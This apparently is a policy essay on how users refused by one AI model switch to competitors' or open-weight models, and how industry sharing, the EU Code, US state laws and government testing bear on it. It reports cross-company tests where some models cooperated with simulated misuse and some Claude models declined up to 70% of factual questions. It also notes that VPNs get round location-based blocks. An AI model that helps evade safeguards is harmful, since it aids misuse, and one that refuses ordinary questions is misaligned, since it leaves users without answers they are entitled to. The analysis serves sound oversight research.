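Warnings between companies are aimed at switching by people with harmful aims, which trusted access doesn't address. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies had agreed to share information about ways around safeguards, threats, and capabilities that cause concern. The group doesn't seem to publish how many warnings its members exchange or what they do with them, so outsiders can't tell how much switching this prevents.

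In the earlier example of 100 banned accounts, a perfect warning system would catch the 30 people who went to a competitor. It couldn't affect the 20 who started running an open-weight model, because no company can act on a warning about them. Anthropic could ban the Claude accounts of one actor in its report, who was building electronic-warfare software, but nobody could switch off the private model that the actor also ran on an internal network.

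Catching even the 30 would be hard if they used new names, email addresses and payment cards. The reseller's operator returned to Anthropic with new identities. Descriptions of methods stay useful longer than lists of accounts, because a method is harder to replace than an email address.

Sharing is more developed in child protection. Lantern, a programme that the industry group Tech Coalition launched in November 2023, lets companies exchange signals such as usernames, email addresses and digital fingerprints of known abuse images. A signal isn't proof, so each company has to investigate before it acts. During the pilot, the file-hosting service Mega shared web addresses that helped Meta remove more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and accounts.

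That result doesn't transfer easily to chatbots. Every platform can look for the fingerprint of a known image, but a request for help with malware can take many forms. Abuse images are also clearly illegal almost everywhere, whereas a question about a virus or an exploit is often legitimate.

Privacy law is one reason companies share less than they could. Under the EU's data protection rules, a company needs a legal basis to give another company personal data, and the rules are especially strict about data on criminal offences. A company can fairly safely pass on a description of an attack with the names removed, but not a customer's identity and conversations, particularly when it only suspects wrongdoing.

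Competition law limits how companies can work together to prevent switching. Rivals may generally warn each other about an attacker, but they risk an investigation if they discuss prices, release dates or which customers to turn away. An agreement that every company will refuse the same kind of request would limit switching far more than a warning system could, but it would also look more like collusion. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from antitrust claims when they shared technical signs of an attack. It lapsed in October 2025, and Congress then revived it only temporarily.

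### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some outer safeguards relaxed, and they published the results in August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to cooperate with simulated misuse than OpenAI's o3 or its own Claude models. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while o3 and o4-mini answered more but made more mistakes.

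The second result matters for accidents. Someone who gets no answer from a cautious model may take the question to one that guesses.

A developer would need this kind of evidence before claiming that a competitor's safeguards are weaker than its own. It is better than a comparison of published scores because the same testers used the same requests. But the companies tested each model alone, so they didn't measure what two models could do together, how many requests at least one model would answer, or which models real users went to. The models are also long out of date, and the two companies don't seem to have published a second exchange.

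Contracts can hinder such tests. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products, and shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over a suspected breach. It said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. A company that needs a competitor's permission to run tests may hesitate to publish results that embarrass that competitor.

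### What the EU Code says about other models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and no Chinese developer was among the original signatories. The Act's duties still apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

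Other models already affect which models fall under the rules. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. This is a moving baseline. As the leading models improve, a model that stays the same could drop out of the group, even if it is exactly as dangerous as before. (The Act also presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belong in the group, which makes this less likely in practice.)

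The Code lets a company do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have passed the full risk assessment. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios, score at most negligibly higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, and have no other known difference that could increase the risk. If it meets these conditions, the company can skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code otherwise expects for that risk.

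Because the new model's scores can't be meaningfully higher, this rule largely avoids the gradual rise in risk that comes from allowing each release to add 5%. But it still considers one model at a time. If two models are each as safe as the reference, a user could achieve more with both than with either alone, and twice as many people might use them.

The Code doesn't settle whether a company can choose a competitor's model as its reference. It requires the company to have enough insight into the reference model, including how its safeguards work, and assumes the company has this for its own models. A competitor's closed model would almost never qualify. An open-weight model might, since anyone can inspect it, but developers rarely release the training data as well.

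The Code compares models with open ones more explicitly in its security commitment, which requires companies to protect their models from theft. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is sensible because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free.

The Code doesn't say which capabilities to compare when deciding whether a model is "inferior", or how large the difference has to be. The gap between open and closed models depends on the test, so a closed model could be worse than an open one overall and still better at the task a thief cares about. A cautious company would claim the exemption only if an open model was at least as good in every dangerous area.

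### The missing baseline

For ordinary release decisions, the Code tells companies to set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. The biggest gap is that it doesn't say whether they may subtract the risk that competitors' models already create. A company could argue that its model adds almost nothing to what people can get elsewhere, and the Commission could reply that the Act concerns the risk from that company's model. No public decision seems to have addressed either argument.

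OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May to meet both the EU Code and California's law, but it doesn't fully explain how other companies' models count in its risk assessments. For biological and chemical weapons, the middle of its three risk tiers keeps the Preparedness Framework's fixed 2021 baseline. But the lowest tier for hacking covers help "equivalent to publicly available resources", and OpenAI doesn't specify there whether another company's chatbot is such a resource. OpenAI also lists market analyses and insights from other deployed models as possible inputs to its risk assessments, but doesn't explain how they affect the result.

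The legal document also counts incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage as severe harm, a much lower bar than the Preparedness Framework sets. The Preparedness Framework contains OpenAI's competitor clause. Even if OpenAI relaxed a safeguard because the change would not add to the risk of the largest disasters, it would still have to find the risk of these smaller ones acceptable.

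Researchers have begun to organise test results by the Code's four risk categories, as Emmerson and colleagues do in their dashboard, but the Code has no provision for calculating the combined risk from all models.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect a year later. The governor signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law.

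| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same group |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

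The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state would then have had to decide whether a risk can be reasonable because a competitor's model already poses it. The final version relies on transparency instead.

Both laws regulate each developer separately. A company has to explain how it assesses and limits the catastrophic risk from its own models, but it can comply in full without finding out where users go after it refuses their requests. Because of the revenue threshold, a small company with a powerful model and weak safeguards has fewer duties than a large, careful one, though refused users may be more likely to switch to the small one.

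California's definition of catastrophic risk covers one kind of substitute. It excludes the risk from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook to show that information was already available, but not a competitor's chatbot. This sets a pre-AI baseline, at least for information, and prevents two companies from each using the other's model as an excuse.

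The definition also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Applying this to an attack that used two models would require working out what each model added. Running the weaker model alone, as in the tests of model pairs, would be the natural way to find out, but the law doesn't require it.

### Laws aimed at what a tool does

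Some laws regulate a particular use of AI, regardless of which company supplies the tool. Under these laws, switching to another company's product doesn't exempt the user or the supplier, as long as the law applies to both companies.

Fake sexual images are the clearest example. In England and Wales, creating such an image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to create one, has been a crime since February 2026. The offence applies whether the person used a specialised app, a general chatbot or a model on a home computer. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to add AI systems that make these images to the AI Act's list of banned practices, with compliance due in December. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act's requirement that platforms remove images within 48 hours of a valid request took effect on 19 May 2026, eight months after the study of deepfake forums ended.

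Rules of this kind can reach general-purpose products as well as specialised ones. In January 2026, after people used Grok to make large numbers of sexualised images of real women, X announced that it would block such images in places where they are illegal. People can easily get round a location-based block with a VPN, as Italy's ban on ChatGPT showed, and in this case anyone who did so would also escape a safeguard.

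A supplier can respond to a regulator by leaving one country and staying open in others. In November 2025, a company based in Britain that ran three popular "nudify" services blocked Australian users after a formal warning from Australia's regulator, eSafety. The regulator's figures covered visits to those services but didn't track the users who lost access, so nobody knows how many used a VPN, chose another app or stopped.

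It is hard to show that laws against these tools have driven services abroad, partly because many were abroad already. For example, Italy's data protection authority had to address its October 2025 order against the nudify app Clothoff to a company in the British Virgin Islands. The best evidence of services moving abroad still comes from the American laws against sex trafficking, after which advertisements increased on foreign sites.

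California and New York have laws specifically for companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a companion is artificial where users might be misled, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind minors every three hours to take a break. Users can sue for violations. New York has had a similar law since November 2025. California defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, such as sustaining a relationship over many conversations, so a teenager who switches apps should find the same basic protections.

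Function-based laws depend on having an operator to regulate. Some Chinese users rebuilt their AI companions on their own computers after China's rules changed. California's law wouldn't protect someone who did the same, because nobody is providing a service to that person. Function-based laws therefore limit switching between companies fairly well on paper, but they hardly limit switching to open-weight models unless they also make the use itself illegal.

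### Governments that test many models

A public body can compare models from companies that would not share information with each other. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both do this. Their joint tests of Kimi K3 and separate tests of GLM-5.2 provide some of the best evidence on whether an open-weight model can replace a closed one. They also get access to some restricted models. SecurityBrief UK reports that OpenAI let both bodies evaluate the abilities and safeguards of GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for verified defenders.

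No published rule appears to make a model's release depend on either body's findings. Developers mostly provide access voluntarily, and they can either use the findings to fix a safeguard or ignore them. Neither body can do much about an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

Governments make binding decisions, but their connection to these tests is unclear. The US government published no test results to support its binding order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. It also helps Anthropic review every application for Specialized Access, which gives organisations the least restricted models. Those decisions are based on who the applicants are and what they are authorised to test, rather than on a comparison of models. In the EU, the Commission can evaluate a model itself, demand changes and, in serious cases, order its withdrawal. It doesn't seem to have publicly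 used that power in response to what several models could do together.

Britain has also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which is meant to speed up medical research and keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that it will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google DeepMind plans to provide trusted access to its models. A lab that works with three competing developers could test their models together, including whether a user refused by one can get help from another. But up to two-thirds of the money would come from two of the companies whose models the lab might have to criticise, and users who are refused may be most likely to turn to models from companies outside the arrangement.
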